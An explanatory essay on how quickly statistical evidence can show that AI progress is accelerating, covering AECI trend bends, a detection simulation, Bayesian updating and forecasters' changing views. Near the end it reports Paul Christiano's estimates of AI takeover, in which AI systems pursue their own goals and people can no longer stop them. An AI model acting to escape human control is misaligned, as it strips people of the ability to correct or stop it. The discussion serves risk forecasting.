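Suppose the best score on an index has been rising 15 points a year and the pace doubles to 30. The old and new trends are 3.75 points apart after three months and 15 points apart after a year. If a single score can be off by 3 points in either direction, the first model after the change gives almost no evidence that the pace has changed, and a forecaster needs scores from enough models to measure the new slope.

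The table assumes that a record-setting model is released on the day of the change and another every three months, which is close to the average rate since late 2021. The last two columns give the 95% margin of error on the measured pace, in points a year.

| Time since the change | Gap between the trends | Margin if scores are good to ±3 | Margin if scores are good to ±5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.75 points | ±17 | ±31 |
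| 6 months | 7.5 points | ±8.5 | ±15 |
| 9 months | 11.25 points | ±5.4 | ±9.7 |
| 12 months | 15 points | ±3.8 | ±6.8 |

With average luck, the forecaster can reject the old pace once the margin falls below 15 points a year, the difference between the two paces. That takes about six months in either column. A 1.3-fold speed-up adds only 4.5 points a year, so detecting it would take about a year with the smaller error and eighteen months with the larger one.

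The larger error is realistic for the newest models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the model a score of 161.98 on the company's own index, AECI, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. The table shows a best case, because it assumes that the forecaster knows when the pace changed and that only measurement error moves a model off the trend.

### Where to put the bend

Anthropic published its first AECI trend when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company fitted one straight line to its earlier record-setting models and another to its later ones. It tried three dates for the bend between the lines, and the choice mattered a great deal. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the system card, lists the slopes.

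| Bend placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28x |

Moving the bend from Opus 4.5 to the next model, Opus 4.6, more than doubles the apparent acceleration. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview. Over that span, a 3-point error in one score changes the slope by 18 points a year, which is more than the old pace. Over the four and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the same error changes the slope by about 8 points a year. The 4.28x figure is therefore mostly a result of the very short window. Mythos Preview's score was also unusually uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

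Anthropic published all three ratios, which is better than publishing only the most dramatic one, because searching for the best date makes a bend look more significant than it is. If a test at one date chosen in advance gives a false alarm 5% of the time, ten independent tests give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Anthropic also refitted the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to check whether every new model looks like a trend break when it first appears.

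Even if the trend has really bent upward, the scores alone can't establish why. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains in Mythos Preview and concluded that the gains came from human research, with little help from the weaker models of the time. If Mythos Preview sped up research, the effect would appear only in the scores of later models. Todd considered four explanations for the jump and thought the two most plausible were a fluke and an unusually large increase in training compute.

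The next models' scores seemed to support him. Opus 4.7 scored about one point above Anthropic's old trend, compared with nearly six points above it for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5, released in June, scored 159.46, and Mythos 5.1 scored about 2.5 points more in September. Over three months, scores would rise 3.75 points at the old pace and 7.5 at double that pace. Anthropic concluded that the jump had probably been a one-time event that shifted the whole trend line upward. But the intervals around these scores are 9 to 11 points wide, so the comparison was weak evidence for either view.

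Two months later, METR used unreleased models to estimate that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration then under way. So the first outside estimate came thirteen months after the date METR gives for the change. Part of the delay is statistical, and part is because Anthropic had not released its best models.

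### A test of the alarm

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method, on which the AECI is based, would detect a speed-up. They simulated a world in which about 60 models a year are tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and the pace of progress suddenly doubles. Using only the benchmark scores, their program estimated each model's ability, fitted a line with one bend to the best models' abilities, and reported a speed-up if the line was sufficiently steeper after the bend than before it.

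With moderate noise, the program detected the doubling within two or three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which rose about fourfold when noise increased from half the baseline level to four times the baseline. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did, but the program detected a fourfold acceleration barely sooner than a doubling.

Two or three months is faster than the table above allows, but the method gains that speed by accepting more false alarms. Ho and colleagues' false-alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and on how long the program had been monitoring the data. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, and suggest that methods designed for data that arrive one point at a time could do better.

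### Three curves through the same points

For a while, growth whose pace keeps rising looks almost the same as steady growth, or even as growth that is about to level off. The three series below are invented.

| Period | Logistic, ceiling 2,000 | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 | 10 | 10.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 38 |
| 3 | 81 | 80 | 77 |
| 4 | 159 | 160 | 161 |
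| 6 | 533 | 640 | 759 |
| 8 | 1,209 | 2,560 | 3,979 |
| 10 | 1,731 | 10,240 | 23,105 |

Through period 4, the logistic and superexponential series stay within about 4% of the exponential, although the quantity has grown 16-fold. Measurements accurate to 5% can't distinguish them. By period 6 they differ by almost a fifth, and by period 10 the superexponential is more than 13 times as high as the logistic. Growth rates give an earlier hint, since the superexponential series goes from 1.9x a period to 2.08x. But a growth rate combines the errors of two measurements, which can easily hide a change this small.

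Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves ran into the same problem with real scores.

### What to believe in the meantime

People who can't wait for more data can use Bayes' rule to combine a base rate with the evidence they have. A 5% starting probability of a take-off means odds of 1 to 19. If the evidence is ten times as likely with a take-off as without one (a likelihood ratio of 10), the odds become 10 to 19, or a probability of about 34%.

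| Starting probability | Evidence 3 times likelier | 10 times likelier | 30 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 61% |
| 20% | 43% | 71% | 88% |

The rows correspond roughly to different reference classes. Among the 38 technologies that AI Impacts studied, the chance of a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress was under 1% in any given two years. AI's own record suggests a higher chance, around 20% in any one year, because the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows one change of pace in about four years of data. That is a high starting estimate for a take-off, since a change of pace doesn't have to last or come from a feedback loop. Still, two reasonable people who start from different reference classes could look at the same strong evidence and put the chance of a take-off at 9% and 71%.

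The probability of a take-off also depends on which alternatives are considered. A doubled slope may be ten times as likely under a take-off as under an unchanged trend, but no more likely than under a temporary boost from a new training method. If the starting probabilities are 5% for a take-off, 15% for a temporary boost and 80% for the old trend, the doubled slope raises the probability of a take-off to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.08), or 18%. That is about half the result of comparing a take-off with the old trend alone. METR's 1.9x is likewise strong evidence against an unchanged pace at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence against a temporary boost.

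Another common mistake is to count the same evidence several times. Suppose benchmark scores, revenue and chip rents each look three times as likely under a take-off as under a continued trend. If they were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 27, which would raise a 5% probability of a take-off to 59%. If all three rose because programmers adopted one product, Claude Code, the ratio is still only 3, and the probability rises to 14%. The right figure is probably between these, since better coding agents would raise all three but each also has causes of its own.

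False alarms limit how much evidence a statistical test can provide. Even if Ho and colleagues' method detected every real acceleration, a false-alarm rate of 38% would make an alarm only 2.6 times as likely when there is an acceleration as when there isn't. An alarm would then raise a 5% probability of acceleration to about 12%.

### Todd's five indicators

In spring 2026, Todd started from the view that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun. He listed five things that would help to answer the question within three months.

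| Indicator | Spring 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's time horizon at 80% success | About 1 hour for Opus 4.6, and about 6 hours expected for Mythos Preview | Unclear, since even its 50% horizon was at the limit of METR's test |
| Next big releases above trend on the ECI | Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's trend but above Anthropic's | Not clearly for public models, but yes for Anthropic's unreleased ones |
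| Anthropic's revenue growth | 10x a year over the longer term, and 81x annualised in the first quarter | Slowed to an annualised 4.7x in the third quarter |
| Better estimates of uplift | An informal staff survey, with an average of 4x | More evidence, but still no controlled experiment |
| Chip rents | Up 30% in four months | Up 50% since December by early July |

METR's time-horizon estimate for Mythos Preview, about 16 hours, neither confirmed nor ruled out a jump. Todd had estimated from the model's AECI score that it would succeed half the time on tasks of about 40 hours, but the longest task in the test took 30 hours.

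On the second indicator, the best public score in June was close to the post-2024 trend but not above it. Revenue growth slowed towards OpenAI's rate, as Todd had thought it might once Anthropic could win no more of the market from its rival. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded on 3 July, Wiblin noted that renting an H100 chip cost slightly more than it had two years before.

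The evidence on uplift has changed the most. In the spring, Todd doubted the staff's estimate of 4x. He preferred an estimate that AI had made their labour about 1.6 times as productive, which would speed up progress by only about 1.2x. Since then, METR has put the speed-up at Anthropic near 2x, with AI as the main cause. Anthropic has also begun to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that since August, Claude has led 26% of that work and contributed to more than 90% of it. These figures show how far automation has gone, but the tasks Claude leads could still be unimportant ones. An experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI would be more informative. In August, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR considered such an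 experiment extremely valuable but hard to organise.

More than seven months later, rents and uplift have moved towards an acceleration, but revenue has moved away from one. The two benchmark indicators, which Todd expected to be the clearest signal, are still unresolved for public models.

### How forecasters moved

Paul Christiano stated his views on a take-off several times during the year. In March, in a passage Wiblin quotes, he wrote that a relatively fast take-off could start very soon, and that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. Around September he put the chance of a sustained acceleration at 50%. By his second Hinton Lecture, in Toronto on 10 November, his estimate had risen to about two thirds, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), though he called the data low-confidence.

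By Bayes' rule, going from 50% to two thirds means treating two months of news as twice as likely under a sustained acceleration as without one. This is a modest update, given that those months included METR's report and a large number of AI proofs. Christiano said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than the previous decade had. He also cited a test of freelance jobs taking about ten hours each, on which AI's success rate rose from under 2% to about 40% in a year. A score can rise that quickly when many of the tasks are similarly hard, so the mathematics is probably the better evidence. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) describes how he reasons from mathematics to machine learning. He argues that machine learning is similar but messier and needs more compute, and that companies are trying much harder to automate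 it.

Christiano's most widely reported numbers concern an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. A takeover and a take-off are different events, and either could happen without the other. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, from October, reports that he saw a real chance that within six to 18 months there would be AI systems people could hardly defeat if the systems turned against them. On 9 November he spoke of a high risk of takeover within three years. He said the odds would be close to even if companies built AI as fast as they could, but he expected them to go more slowly. He stressed that any such number is a personal opinion and doesn't come from a model.

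In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says he expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within the next year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research.

In January, Wiblin would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027, could imagine it in 2028, and found it plausible by 2029 or 2030. In July he moved each of these dates about a year earlier, because useful agents had arrived sooner than he expected, revenue had soared, and running the models had turned out cheaper than he had feared. The fast growth of METR's time horizon didn't change his forecast, because he had already expected it.

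METR's November report also changed some people's forecasts more than others. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his, since he already believed research was speeding up. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. People who had given the result a low probability had more reason to change their minds. A wave of shortened timelines after one report therefore partly reflects how many people had been too sceptical, and it isn't new evidence in itself.

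Some forecasters didn't shorten their timelines. In November, Naam and Kapoor still pointed to the gap between benchmarks and real or open-ended work. A commenter on Todd's post no longer expected time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, because a junior programmer who can finish a task of several weeks alone is still far from able to lead a large project.

Wiblin also thought there was a real chance of slower progress lasting until the mid-2030s. He argued that nobody knows how many different skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people, or how much training on checkable problems helps with messy ones. He put particular weight on two businesses that Andon Labs has handed over to AI managers. A café in Stockholm opened with $18,000 in the bank and had $2,000 left after two months. Its AI manager had ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. A shop in San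 Francisco saw its balance fall from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of the rent. If either business began to make money in competition with human managers, Wiblin would take it as a sign that AI was close to doing entire jobs.
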